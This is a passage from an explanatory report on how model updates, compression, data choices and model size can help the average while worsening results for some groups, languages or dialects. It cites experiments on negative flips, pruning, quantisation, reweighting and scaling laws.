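In the first row, accuracy hardly changed, but the new model failed on about one in seven of the questions the old one had answered correctly. In mathematics, Llama's accuracy rose by 8.6 points, but the new version failed on more than a third of the problems the old one had solved. Echterhoff and colleagues found more flips when the two versions had similar accuracy than when the new one was much better.

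Many flips from right to wrong may have little to do with the improvement itself. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* also covers parsers, which analyse the grammar of a sentence. When the researchers retrained a parser and changed only the random starting values, 3.4% to 3.7% of sentences went from a fully correct analysis to an incorrect one. When they switched to a different parser design, the share of fully correct sentences rose by about two points, and 3.8% of sentences went from right to wrong, only slightly more than with the random change alone.

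Developers can also avoid some of the flips. Echterhoff and colleagues trained the new model further to imitate the old version wherever its own prediction of the next word was wrong, and the new version elsewhere. For Llama 2, this reduced the negative flip rate on passages from 10.3% to 6.1%, and accuracy rose to 79.5%. In school mathematics, the rate fell only from 8.5% to 7.6%.

Neither study sorted the flips by subgroup, so these rates cannot show whether any group got worse. But a third of the previously solved problems were lost, so performance on some kinds of problem could have fallen a lot.

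### A new model for mortgage lending

Changing a lender's model can change the price of a loan. In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) studied what might happen if US mortgage lenders replaced traditional statistical models with machine learning. They used data on past mortgages to compare how the two kinds of model predicted which borrowers would default.

Machine learning predicted default better overall, but Black and Hispanic borrowers were disproportionately less likely to gain from it. A borrower gains here if the new model rates them as less likely to default, since a lender could then offer a lower interest rate. A borrower it rates as riskier may have to pay more, even if the new estimate is more accurate. In a simulated credit market, machine learning increased differences in interest rates both between and within groups.

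They attributed most of this to the new model's greater flexibility in fitting the data, and less to its ability to infer race from other information. The study compares models on past loans and simulates the resulting prices, so it is evidence of a plausible harm, not a record of what happened when a lender switched models.

### Why there are so few comparisons

Very few studies compare successive versions of a model across groups of people. HAPI does so for accents and gender, but the results above end in 2022. Two studies from 2026 compare models in other ways. Cacioli sorted the changes in Llama and Qwen by academic subject, and so could not show which users got worse results. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* offers a statistical test of whether a model has lost accuracy after a developer makes it cheaper or faster to run. Such a test is necessary because small numerical errors can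 change a model's answers even after a modification that should in theory have no effect on them.

Providers are better placed to make these comparisons, but their release notes contain little detail. OpenAI's post on the difference between two versions of GPT-3 gave only two examples of their output. In 2020, *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems*, by Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues, observed that developers relied solely on aggregate performance when they updated models.

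Eyuboglu and colleagues interviewed eight people who develop or use such services. All five developers said they typically notify users of updates, but they mainly announce new capabilities and seldom include detailed figures or mention what got worse. One said their team didn't report on types of data it hadn't examined. Another said that paying customers may get more detailed figures under a confidentiality agreement, but the public never sees those figures.

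The interviews also suggest that a provider with thousands of customers can't easily tell which slices matter to them, because it doesn't know what each customer does with the service. Customers could do the testing themselves, but one engineer said that rerunning a large test after every update would be expensive, and an open-source developer said that their project had no test set.

Customers may therefore discover a loss only when their product stops working properly. *Zeno* (2023), which draws on interviews with 18 practitioners, describes a team that used Google's speech service to transcribe recordings. After an update, the service stopped detecting filler words such as "um", which the team's product needed, so the team switched to Amazon. Many other customers may have preferred transcripts without filler words, in which case average satisfaction could have risen.

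A customer may not notice a problem with an update until the provider has withdrawn the old version. After that, the customer can compare the two versions only if they saved the old one's answers. Several people interviewed by Eyuboglu and colleagues said they might want to stay with an old version if it worked better for them, but doubted that providers would keep it running.

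## Which training choices raise the average at a group's expense?

A new model usually differs from the old one in its data, design and training method, so outsiders can't tell which change caused a group's accuracy to fall. Researchers therefore train models that differ in a single choice and compare the results for each group. In such experiments, some groups lost accuracy when researchers cropped the training photographs, added data from one group, let a model decline hard questions or compressed a finished model. Some of these losses shrank or disappeared when other researchers used cleaner labels or better methods.

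### Cropping the training photographs

Developers of image classifiers usually alter the photographs during training, a practice called data augmentation. In random cropping, the training program cuts a random piece out of a photograph, enlarges it and keeps the original label. This gives the model more varied examples, and it usually does better on new photographs as a result. The standard setting allows pieces as small as 8% of the photograph.

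Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun varied this limit in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2022). They trained ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and averaged the results of 20 training runs. Average accuracy rose as they allowed smaller pieces, but accuracy fell from 68% to 46% on barn spiders and from 62% to 40% on academic gowns.

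Their explanation is that a small piece of an image may no longer match its label. A piece of a graduation photograph might show only the cap, yet the training program still labels it "academic gown". They prove that a model which perfectly fits such mislabelled pieces must be wrong about what some images show. Some classes allow smaller pieces than others before the label stops fitting, so one setting for all classes will suit some better than others.

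Few classes lost accuracy, and the number depended on the model. In a statistical test at 99% confidence, cropping lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on 2.6% of classes. Chance alone should produce at most about 1%, so some of the losses were real. For two newer designs, the share was 0.7% with a vision transformer and zero with ConvNeXt.

In *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024), Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues repeated the ResNet-50 experiment and tried two remedies. The table gives accuracy for the 50 classes that strong cropping hurt most and for the other 950.

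| Cropping during training | All classes | 50 worst-hit classes | Other 950 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild (pieces of at least 60%) | 74.7% | 59.1% | 75.5% |
| Strong (pieces of at least 8%) | 76.8% | 53.9% | 78.0% |
| Strong, but none for the classes it hurts | 76.1% | 43.0% | 77.9% |
| Strong, but adjusted for 50 classes that attract wrong answers | 76.7% | 56.3% | 77.8% |

Moving from mild to strong cropping raised the average by 2.1 points, but the worst-hit classes lost 5.2 points. Those classes make up 5% of the total, so their loss lowered the average by only 0.26 points. The 5.2-point loss is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers chose the classes that fell the most.

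Much of the loss in accuracy also came from the labels. ImageNet gives each photograph one label, even if it shows several objects, and some classes mean almost the same thing, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". When Kirichenko and colleagues accepted any label that human reviewers found plausible, the worst-hit classes lost about 1 point instead of 5, and the number of classes that lost more than 4 points fell from 83 to 37. With the new labels, accuracy on barn spiders, the most striking example in the original study, was highest under the strongest cropping.

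The remaining losses mostly involved classes that look alike or appear together. If a crop of a car photograph shows only a wheel, the model learns to call wheels cars, and accuracy on the class "wheel" falls. The first remedy in the table backfired because it stopped the cropping of wheel photographs, while the misleading crops came from car photographs. Kirichenko and colleagues instead adjusted the cropping for classes like "car", which the model had begun to assign to images of other things. That recovered nearly half of the loss and lowered the average by only 0.1 points.

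Of the 104 classes with fewer training photographs than the rest, 21% were among the worst affected, compared with at most 10% of all classes. When cropping makes two classes harder to tell apart, training a model to minimise its average error can lead it to favour the more common one.

A loss can also carry over to a later product. Developers often take a model trained on ImageNet and train only its final layer for a new task. Balestriero and colleagues did this with iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of 10,000 species. Accuracy on one species fell from 70% to 30% when the original training used cropping. A single species is weak evidence of how common such losses are, but a developer who chose the starting model by its ImageNet average would have had no warning of this one.

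### Adding data from one group

More training data usually helps, but it can also change which mistakes a model makes. Suppose a training set contains 60 photos of cats and 40 of dogs, all too blurry for the model to tell apart. The model makes the fewest mistakes by calling them all cats. If the developer adds 30 equally blurry photos of dogs, the model makes the fewest mistakes by calling them all dogs, but then it gets every cat wrong.

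In *Distributionally Robust Group Backwards Compatibility*, Bertran, Martinez and colleagues (2021) tested this on Waterbirds (pictures of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds) and on the celebrity portraits labelled by hair colour. They trained a first model on 40% of the training data, then added all the remaining examples from one group, trained a second model and compared the two. The table shows the results when they trained both models in the ordinary way, to minimise average error.

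| Examples added | Change for the worst-hit group | Change for the group that gained most |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | −5.0 points | +0.3 points |
| Landbirds on water | −5.0 points | +6.7 points |
| Waterbirds on water | −3.6 points | +8.3 points |
| Waterbirds on land | −1.3 points | +15.6 points |
| Women who are not blond | −8.6 points | +1.8 points |
| Blond men | −0.8 points | +19.8 points |

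In every case at least one group got worse, so these are absolute regressions. The size of the loss depended on which group's data the researchers added. Landbirds on land were already common in the training set, and adding more of them produced almost no gain for any group and made one group 5 points worse. Blond men and waterbirds on land were rare, and adding more of them produced a large gain with a small loss.

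A developer who collects the easiest data to get will usually collect more of what is already common. These results suggest that this is the worse choice for the other groups. However, the experiment is more extreme than most real updates because all the new data came from one group. Bertran and colleagues also do not report how the overall average changed.

The largest loss came from a change of training method. When the researchers trained the first model to protect its worst-served group but trained the second in the ordinary way, the worst-hit group in the celebrity portraits lost 48 points, averaged over the four possible additions. A developer who replaces a model without knowing it was trained with such protection could accidentally cause a similar loss.

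New data can also introduce a misleading cue. If one hospital treats sicker patients than another, a model trained on chest X-rays from both can learn to recognise the hospital, for instance from the marks its scanner leaves, and use that to guess the diagnosis. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that adding X-rays from a second hospital often lowered worst-group accuracy, even when they tested the model on patients from both hospitals.

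### Letting a model decline to answer

A developer can raise a model's accuracy without retraining it by having it decline to answer when its confidence is low, and perhaps pass the case to a person. This works well if the model is less confident when it is wrong. But a model that relies on a misleading cue can be confident even when it is wrong, and its mistakes fall mostly on the group for which the cue fails.

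Suppose a model classifies 900 photographs in which the background matches the bird and 100 in which it doesn't. In the first group, it is confident about 700 photographs and gets 690 of those right. It gets 150 of the other 200 right. In the second group, it is confident about 40 and gets only 16 right, because the background misleads it. It gets 36 of the other 60 right.

| | Background matches | Background misleads | All photographs |
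|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the model answers everything | 93.3% | 52% | 89.2% |
| Share answered when it may decline | 78% | 40% | 74% |
| Accuracy on the photographs it answers | 98.6% | 40% | 95.4% |

Letting the model decline cases raises average accuracy on the cases it answers by about six points but lowers the smaller group's by 12. Whether that group is worse off depends on what happens to the declined cases. Out of 100 cases, its wrong answers fall from 48 to 24, which is an improvement if a person quickly handles the declined ones. If the user gets nothing when the model declines, the group's correct answers fall from 52 to 16.

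In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found that letting models decline to answer raised average accuracy on five image and text datasets but widened the gaps between groups. For some groups, accuracy fell as the model declined more often. When the researchers started from a model that was about equally accurate for every group, declining raised accuracy for every group. So the harm came from letting a model decline when it was already less accurate for one group.

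### Removing connections

Large models are expensive to run, so developers often compress them during or after training. They usually aren't trying to raise the average score, and they accept compression if the score barely falls. A small group's losses can then go unnoticed, as they can when the average rises, because a small group has little effect on the average.

One method is pruning, which sets many of a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) to zero. In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier to recognise blond hair in the celebrity portraits and pruned it to different degrees. Removing half of the weights raised accuracy from 94.73% to 94.81%, while removing 95% lowered it to 93.39%.

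The researchers concluded that pruning amplifies bias against groups that are rare in the data. At 95% pruning, the rate at which the model wrongly labelled men as blond rose by 49.5% relative to the original rate, while the rate for women rose by 6.3%. Only 0.85% of the training portraits show blond men, while 14% show blond women.

| Group | Wrongly labelled blond | Blond people missed | All errors |
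|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.9% → 1.4% | 62.7% → 67.9% | 2.4% → 3.0% |
| Women | 4.1% → 4.4% | 19.1% → 26.8% | 7.2% → 8.9% |
| Younger people | 2.6% → 2.7% | 21.4% → 28.6% | 5.2% → 6.2% |
| Older people | 3.2% → 4.3% | 24.5% → 33.1% | 5.7% → 7.8% |

The 49.5% increase for men amounts to half a percentage point, and men were still much less likely than women to be wrongly labelled. Women's overall accuracy fell by about three times as many percentage points as men's, so the results don't support a simple claim that pruning hurt men more than women. The evidence that pruning hurt older people more than younger people is stronger. Their error rate started slightly higher and rose by about twice as many percentage points.

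Later work found that much of the problem depends on how developers prune. In *Bias in Pruned Vision Models*, Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh (2023) used the same portraits and type of classifier, but trained for longer and removed the smallest weights across the whole model instead of an equal share from each layer. They also trained each model to predict 40 features at once, such as smiling or wearing a necktie. Average accuracy rose from 90.4% without pruning to 91.3% with 95% of the weights removed and 91.5% with 99% removed.

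The bias measure compares a model's answers with the facts. If 60% of the people who have a feature are men, but 65% of those the model says have it are men, the model has exaggerated the link by five percentage points. This exaggeration rose little until 90% to 95% of the weights were removed, then rose more clearly. With between 95% and 99% removed, the average was still above the original model's while the bias grew. The measure shows that a model relies more on stereotypes, but it doesn't show whether a particular group's accuracy fell.

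Pruned models also gave the less common answer too rarely. The original models gave it about 90% as often as they should have, and models with 99.5% of their weights removed gave it about 81% as often. Part of the bias therefore came from each model's threshold for answering yes. Adjusting that threshold to match the true frequencies, without using information about sex or age, almost eliminated the bias in models with up to 90% of their weights removed.

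### Storing weights less precisely

Developers of language models more often use quantisation, which keeps all the weights but stores each with fewer bits. Marchisio, Dash and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?*, give the simplest version. With N bits, the program computes a step size

Δ = (largest absolute weight) / (2^(N−1) − 1)

and rounds every weight to the nearest multiple of Δ. With 4 bits, the denominator is 7. If the largest weight is 0.7, the step is 0.1, so a weight of 0.26 becomes 0.3 and a weight of 0.04 becomes zero. If a single weight of 7 is present, the step grows to 1 and both of the smaller weights become zero. Better methods use a separate step for each small block of weights, so that one large weight does less damage.

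Marchisio and colleagues compressed four multilingual models with 8 billion to 103 billion weights. When they reduced the weights and intermediate calculations of one model, with 35 billion weights, to 8 bits, its average score in languages other than English rose by 0.2%, mainly because it more often replied in the language the user had asked for. But its score on school mathematics in five of those languages fell from 49.8 to 47.1, while its score on the same problems in English did not change. A developer who checked the average and tested mathematics only in English would have seen no loss.

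At 4 bits the losses were larger. The same model's mathematics score fell by 2.2% in English, 13.1% on average in the other languages and 17.3% in Chinese. On tests that did not include mathematics, a simple 4-bit method lowered the largest model's scores by 0.7% in languages that use the Latin alphabet and 1.9% in the others. With a better 4-bit method, however, that model's mathematics score fell more in English than in the other languages.

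Human ratings showed no difference between scripts. Native-level speakers of several languages compared answers from the original 103-billion-weight model and a 4-bit version, using 150 difficult prompts per language. A 50% win rate for the 4-bit version would mean no loss, and it won about 45% of comparisons both in French and Spanish and in Japanese and Korean. It did worst in French, at about 42%. With 150 prompts, the margin of error for one language is around eight points, so the study could have missed a moderate difference. It also covered only languages with plenty of training data.

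### What newer language models show

Research since then has mostly confirmed that quantisation can widen gaps between languages, especially in small models stored with very few bits. Thomas (2026), in *Language-Conditional Dequantization*, compressed models with fewer than 4 billion weights to 3 bits. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, worsened two to four times as much in other languages as in English. In *The Multilingual Quantization Tax* (2026), English scores on a multiple-choice test fell by at most 5.4%, while scores in some languages with little training data or a non-Latin script fell far more. Qwen 3.5 4B scored 3.6% in Hindi and Yoruba, where random guessing would score 10%. Scores this far below chance suggest the model often failed to give a usable answer.

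*The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation* (2025) found the same pattern in translation. After quantization, Japanese and French stayed close to their original scores, while Zulu and the less well-resourced Indian languages started lower and lost the most. Quantization therefore widened an existing gap by lowering the scores of languages that were already worse served.

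Milder compression does less harm. In *Towards Inclusive NLP*, Alshehhi, Sharshar and Guizani (2025) tested several models in Arabic, English and Indian languages. They found that 4-bit and 8-bit quantisation largely preserved accuracy, while aggressive pruning reduced it, particularly in the bigger models.

Researchers disagree about the cause. Many quantisation methods run the model on a sample of text to decide which weights need the most precision, and that sample is usually in English. If this were the main cause, using a sample in another language should help speakers of that language. Borgersen and Goodwin (2025), in *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance*, compressed Llama 3.3 70B using samples in English, Norwegian and Malayalam. After correcting for the number of tests, they found that the choice of sample made no significant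 difference to scores in English or Norwegian.

That is weaker evidence than the title implies. The experiment varied only the language of the sample, so it cannot rule out that quantisation itself harms some languages more than others. It also tested only one large model, and Norwegian uses the Latin alphabet and is closely related to English. *Calibrating Beyond English* (2026) did find that a multilingual sample helped the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, giving it the best average perplexity over ten languages.

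Better perplexity may not mean better answers. Thomas added correcting weights for each language, amounting to 0.12% of the model's size. These reversed 70% to 83% of the damage to perplexity for languages in non-Latin scripts, but recovered only 17% to 28% of the lost accuracy on a multilingual knowledge test. In Llama, much of the damage occurred in the early layers and spread through the later ones, which made it harder to repair.

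### Copying a larger model

A third way to get a cheaper model is distillation, in which a small model, the student, learns to reproduce the answers of a large one, the teacher. The teacher's answers contain more information than plain labels because they include a probability for each alternative. But if the teacher underestimates a rare class, the student learns to do the same, and it has less capacity to correct the mistake from other examples.

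In *Teacher's Pet*, Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2021) found that distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's predictions, raised the overall accuracy of image classifiers but could lower it for some subgroups, such as classes with few training examples. They traced the drops to teacher errors that the student copied and amplified. When they gave the teacher less influence over the classes on which it was unreliable, the student kept the overall gain and did better on those classes.

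The evidence for language models is less direct. Marchisio and colleagues cite earlier research on translation in which the effects of distillation varied between languages, depending partly on the amount of synthetic training text and the teacher's confidence, while the effects of quantisation were more consistent. Distilling from a teacher that is weak in a language is therefore an obvious risk to the student's performance in that language. Whether distillation appears harmful may also depend on the comparison, since a small model trained without a teacher could be even worse.

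### Filtering text for quality

Language-model developers discard much of the text they collect from the web. They often train a classifier to tell a trusted collection, such as books and encyclopaedia articles, from ordinary web pages, then favour the pages that most resemble the trusted collection. This removes spam and gibberish, but also ordinary writing by people whose style differs from the trusted collection's.

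Even a filter that moderately favors other people's text can greatly reduce a group's share of the training data. If a group wrote 10% of the collected pages, and the filter keeps 30% of its pages but 60% of everyone else's, the group's share falls to 5.3%. The model then has fewer examples of the group's writing, and training tends to devote less of the model's capacity to it.

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) scored articles from US high-school newspapers with the type of filter that OpenAI used for GPT-3, then compared the scores with information about the schools. Articles from larger schools, and from schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas, were more likely to pass as high quality. The scores did not match other reasonable measures of quality, such as factual accuracy.

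The study is good evidence that the filter favoured some writers over others. It did not compare a language model trained on filtered text with one trained on unfiltered text, so it did not measure whether the disfavoured writers would get worse answers. Students from rural schools might still benefit from a model trained on less spam.

### From experiments to products

Most of these experiments compare a model with another version that its users never used. If a provider compresses a new model to 4 bits, the compressed version may be worse in Hindi than the full version but still better than last year's product. Hindi speakers would then see an improvement, although a smaller one than English speakers get. To find out whether the product got worse for Hindi speakers, a researcher would have to compare the compressed model with the one it replaced.

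Providers also make several choices at once, and the effects of those choices can offset or reinforce each other. A provider might add Hindi text to the training data and then lose part of the gain through quantisation. Or it might filter out much of the Hindi text, distil from a teacher that is weak in Hindi and then quantise the result. Experiments that vary one choice at a time can't show how these effects combine.

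Many of the experiments also use classes of photographs as stand-ins for groups of people, but ImageNet results don't show how many people rely on a model to recognise a particular object, such as a bath towel. The multilingual tests represent real users more closely, but they mostly use exam questions and translations. Even the human judges in Marchisio and colleagues' study rated answers to prepared prompts, not to their own requests.

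## Does making models larger close the gaps between groups?

Making a model larger usually improves its results for every group, but the gaps between groups can shrink, stay the same or grow. In experiments with language models, larger models narrowed the gaps between academic subjects but widened the gap between US English and some other varieties of English. Increasing size has also made results worse for some groups, mostly in image classifiers that had learned a misleading cue.

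### When a larger classifier does worse on a small group

A developer who knows that a model performs poorly on a small group can give that group's examples more weight in training. The usual version, called reweighting, weights each example in inverse proportion to the size of its group, so every group has the same total influence. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, used reweighting to train classifiers to recognise blond hair in the celebrity portraits, and made the network up to 96 times wider. The average error fell as the network grew, but the error on the group with the highest error rose from 25.6% to more than 60%.

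A simpler classifier showed the same pattern on Waterbirds when its size was varied from 1 to 10,000 features. The worst-group error was lowest, at 26.6%, with 90 features. In models large enough to classify every training image correctly, it was never below 42.4%. A developer who replaced the 90-feature model with one of these larger models would have improved the average but raised the worst-group error, which is an absolute regression.

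A model is overparameterised if it has more capacity than it needs to fit its training data. Such a model can fit the data in several ways, for example by learning a general rule and memorising the exceptions. Sagawa and colleagues argue that training favours the rule that leaves the fewest exceptions to memorise.

Suppose 900 of 1,000 training images show a bird on its usual background and 100 do not. A rule based on the background gets those 100 wrong. A rule based on the bird's shape, which is harder to make out, might get 20% of all the images wrong, or 200. A large model tends to use the background and memorise the 100 exceptions, which doesn't help it with new birds on unusual backgrounds. A small model can't memorise that many images. If reweighting makes those 100 images count for more in training, the small model has to learn something about shape.

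Reweighting loses its effect on a large model because the model no longer makes mistakes on the training images. In the linear model that Sagawa and colleagues analyse, a large enough classifier ends up the same with or without reweighting.

In simulations, increasing model size harmed the smaller groups only if the majority was large enough and the misleading cue was clear enough compared with the true one. When the groups were equal in size, the largest models had lower worst-group error than any small model. Replacing the misleading cue with noise removed the harm. The researchers also proved that if the majority outnumbers the minority by at least 2,000 to 1 and the misleading cue is precise enough, a large enough linear model gets at least two thirds of new examples from the worst-served group wrong. A small reweighted model can keep that error below a quarter.

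If this explanation is right, discarding examples from the larger groups until all groups are the same size should help. In the bird example, that would leave 100 images of each kind. The background rule would still have 100 exceptions, but the shape rule would have only 40. On the celebrity portraits, Sagawa and colleagues trained a large model on the 3.4% of the training data that remained after balancing. Its worst-group error was 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the small reweighted model, and its average error was about the same. With the groups balanced, larger models did better both on average and on the worst-served group.

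### Why other studies found no harm

In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) trained image and text classifiers of different depths and widths in the ordinary way, which needs no information about groups. They found that increasing model size never hurt performance for the worst-served group and sometimes improved it.

This is consistent with the earlier result. Sagawa and colleagues also tried ordinary training and found that the worst-served group did badly at every model size. With ordinary training, even a small model relies on the misleading cue, so a larger one can't do much worse for that group. Increasing the model's size did harm when reweighting had first made the small model much better for that group.

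Pham and colleagues found gains from size in pre-trained models, which had already learned from a large general collection of images or text. On Waterbirds, a pre-trained network with 152 layers had a worst-group error about 18% lower than one with 18 layers. Larger pre-trained models also did better on pairs of sentences in which a word such as "never" is the misleading cue, but size made little difference on the celebrity portraits. Models trained from scratch did not improve with size on any dataset. Pre-training may help because the model can already recognise features such as a bird's shape, and a rule based on those features leaves fewer exceptions.

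Maity, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?*, prove that greater size always improves results for the minority in the model they study. Both groups in their study have the same kinds of input, but the correct answer for a given input depends on the group, as when the same symptoms point to different illnesses in two populations. No misleading cue is involved, so the proof doesn't apply to Waterbirds. The result also depends on the type of model. They first analysed a plain linear model, in which greater size could make predictions for the minority worse, and turned to a more complex one because the linear result did not match experiments with neural networks.

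LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) found in *The Group Robustness is in the Details* that whether larger models help the worst-served group also depends on the balance between classes. A class is an answer the model can give, such as "blond", and a group is a class combined with a cue, such as blond men. A developer can balance classes without knowing anyone's group. The researchers further trained pre-trained models with 3.4 million to 101 million weights on four datasets. Larger models generally did better on the worst-served group when the classes were suitably balanced. Otherwise, worst-group accuracy stayed flat or fell as the models grew, with the largest falls in detecting toxic comments.

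The best way to balance classes depends on the dataset. Discarding surplus examples from the larger class worked well on the celebrity portraits. It made results worse on Waterbirds, because removing landbirds also removed many of the few landbirds pictured on water. Showing the model the rarer class more often avoids this problem, but in long training runs the model memorised the repeated examples and worst-group accuracy collapsed.

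The table combines the results of these experiments.

| Training method | Worst-served group as the model grows |
|---|---|
| From scratch, ordinary | Little change |
| Pre-trained, ordinary | Improves or changes little in one study, flat or worse in another |
| Small groups reweighted, model large enough to fit every example | Gets worse |
| Equal number of examples from each group | Improves |
| Pre-trained, classes suitably balanced | Usually improves |

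LaBonte and colleagues found the largest gains, of up to 40%, in models that did not fit all their training examples. Among models that did, gains reached 12%. This is consistent with the idea that size becomes harmful when it lets a model memorise the exceptions in its training data. Large language models learn from far more text than they can memorise, so this harm may be less common in them, although none of these experiments tested that.

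A model can improve on average while still using a misleading cue. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that relying on such a cue can reduce average error when the test data resemble the training data.

### Measuring whether a gap closes

For language models, researchers can predict how much a larger model will improve. They use scaling laws, which are formulas that relate a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, to the computation spent on training it. The usual law is

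E(F) = αF^(−β),

where E is the loss, F is the number of arithmetic operations, α sets the starting level and β is the rate of improvement. These laws normally describe an average over many kinds of text.

Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, applied the same idea to gaps. If two groups each follow a law of this kind, the ratio of their losses is

G(F) = γF^Δβ,

where γ is the ratio of the two starting levels and Δβ is the baseline group's rate of improvement minus the other group's. If Δβ is negative, the other group improves faster and the gap narrows. If it is positive, the gap widens, and if it is zero, the ratio stays constant.

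To measure Δβ, they trained 255 language models, 85 on each of three collections of text, using between 10^18 and 10^20 operations. Common Pile contains openly licensed text, including many academic and legal documents. DCLM is filtered web text, and Nemotron-CC mixes web text with machine-written rephrasings. For each number of operations, they tried several combinations of model size and amount of text and used the best one.

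On a widely used multiple-choice test of academic subjects, the Nemotron models' loss on science subjects fell from 2.45 to 1.56 as computation increased a hundredfold. Their loss on humanities fell from 3.16 to 1.61. The ratio therefore fell from 3.16 / 2.45 = 1.29 to 1.61 / 1.56 = 1.03. Because F grew by a factor of 100,

100^Δβ = 1.03 / 1.29 = 0.80, so Δβ ≈ −0.048.

Each tenfold increase in computation reduced the ratio by about 11%. Another tenfold increase at this rate would make loss lower on humanities than on science, so extending the trend far would be unwise. Held and colleagues likewise treat relative scaling laws as a diagnostic tool, not as fundamental laws.

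The same happened with other subjects and on the other collections. The table gives Held and colleagues' figures for how far each subject was behind science with the least and the most computation. Their starting figure for humanities on Nemotron is 21%, not the 29% implied by the ratio above, apparently because they divide the difference by the larger loss.

| Subject | Common Pile | DCLM | Nemotron-CC |
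|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities | 29% → 5% or less | 21% → 12% | 21% → 4% |
| Social sciences | 16% → 5% or less | 8% → 2% | 9% → 0% |
| Health, business and others | 19% → 5% or less | 4% → 0% | 8% → 0% |

Humanities caught up least on DCLM, which Held and colleagues link to the scarcity of good legal and philosophical text on the web, but even there the gap nearly halved. Loss also predicted accuracy well on this test, including for models from other developers, so the gap in the share of questions answered correctly should narrow too.

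### Varieties of English

Results were more mixed for varieties of English. Held and colleagues used the written part of the International Corpus of English, which has about a million words of each national variety, collected consistently. Loss fell for every variety as computation increased. But with each tenfold increase, the gap with US English shrank by 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points for Canada, barely changed for Singapore, and grew by 0.3 to 0.8 points for Nigeria and 0.5 to 0.9 for Sri Lanka.

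Suppose a hundredfold increase in computation reduces loss on US English from 1.00 to 0.70, and loss on Nigerian English starts at 1.04. If the gap grows by 0.8 percentage points per tenfold increase, it rises from 4% to 5.6%, and loss on Nigerian English falls to about 0.74. Nigerian users would have a much better model than before but would be proportionally further behind US users, although the absolute difference would still be about 0.04. Held and colleagues prefer the ratio because a small difference in loss can matter more in a capable model than in a weak one, but they acknowledge that researchers know little about how loss on a dialect relates to a model's usefulness to the people who write in it.

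Varieties of English with more speakers online caught up faster. Across ten varieties, the correlation between the rate of catching up and the estimated number of English-speaking internet users was between 0.82 and 0.84 for the three collections. The size of the initial gap was not clearly correlated with the number of users. A plausible reason is that larger online populations write more of the training text, and a model needs such text to benefit from extra capacity. But ten countries are a small sample, and the user numbers are estimates from when researchers collected the corpus. Countries with many English speakers online may also differ in other ways, such as how closely their written English resembles that of the United States.

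A single measurement can therefore be a poor guide to which group will need help. On DCLM, Canadian English started further behind than Sri Lankan English but overtook it at about 3 × 10^19 operations.

Held and colleagues also varied model size and the amount of training text separately. Making the model larger while holding the text constant changed the gaps in much the same way as increasing both. Giving a small model more text improved the results for every variety but left the gaps almost unchanged, so the changes in this experiment came from model size. The models were tiny by current standards and had no post-training, so a finished product might behave differently. Newer products can also do worse than these experiments suggest. *Connecting the Dots* (2026) found that speech recognition for minority accents sometimes got worse from one generation of systems to the next.

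### Languages that share a model

Languages can compete for a model's capacity. When a developer adds languages to a model without enlarging it, its performance on the languages it already covered often gets worse. Researchers call this the curse of multilinguality. Average performance across all the languages can still rise if the new languages gain more than the old ones lose.

Adding languages to a model can worsen its results in the original ones, even when those keep all their training text. *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026) tested models that read text as images. Adding languages while keeping the text and computation for each one constant lowered results for the original four on all five benchmarks. A larger model recovered the losses and beat the smaller ones on every benchmark. *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026) found that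 more data did not prevent the decline when models converted informal spellings to standard ones. With 12 languages, performance was about 40% below its peak when the training data grew with each added language, and 52% below when the total stayed fixed.

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, estimated how much larger a model must be to avoid the loss. They ran 774 training experiments with models of up to 8 billion weights, and fitted the formula

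loss = L∞ + A·K^φ / N^α + B·K^ψ / D^β,

where K is the number of languages, N is the number of weights and D is the amount of text in each language. L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and text. The second term is the loss due to limited size, and the third is the loss due to limited text.

The estimated value of φ was 0.11, and that of ψ was −0.04. If a developer quadruples the number of languages but keeps the same model size and the same amount of text per language, the second term, which reflects limited model size, grows by a factor of 4^0.11, or about 16%. The third, which reflects limited text, shrinks by about 5%, because what the model learns from one language can help it with others. The net effect depends on the relative sizes of the two terms. In a small model with plenty of text, limited size matters more, so the model's performance in each language gets worse.

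When the number of languages grows by a factor of r, N has to grow by a factor of r^(φ/α) to keep the second term constant. For four times as many languages, Longpre and colleagues recommend 1.4 times as many weights and 2.74 times as much total text. Each language then gets 32% less text than before, and total computation rises by a factor of about 3.8. At the same rates, ten times as many languages would need about 1.75 times as many weights and 5.3 times as much text. Adding weights and adding text both reduce the loss from added languages, but adding weights reduces it more.

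This suggests that the curse is mild and that it is practical for developers to offset it. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) gives more reason for optimism by proving that the capacity a model needs to represent languages well can grow with only the logarithm of their number. Going from 10 languages to 100 would then take no more extra capacity than going from 1 to 10. But the paper also found the curse in actual models, so training doesn't achieve what is possible in theory.

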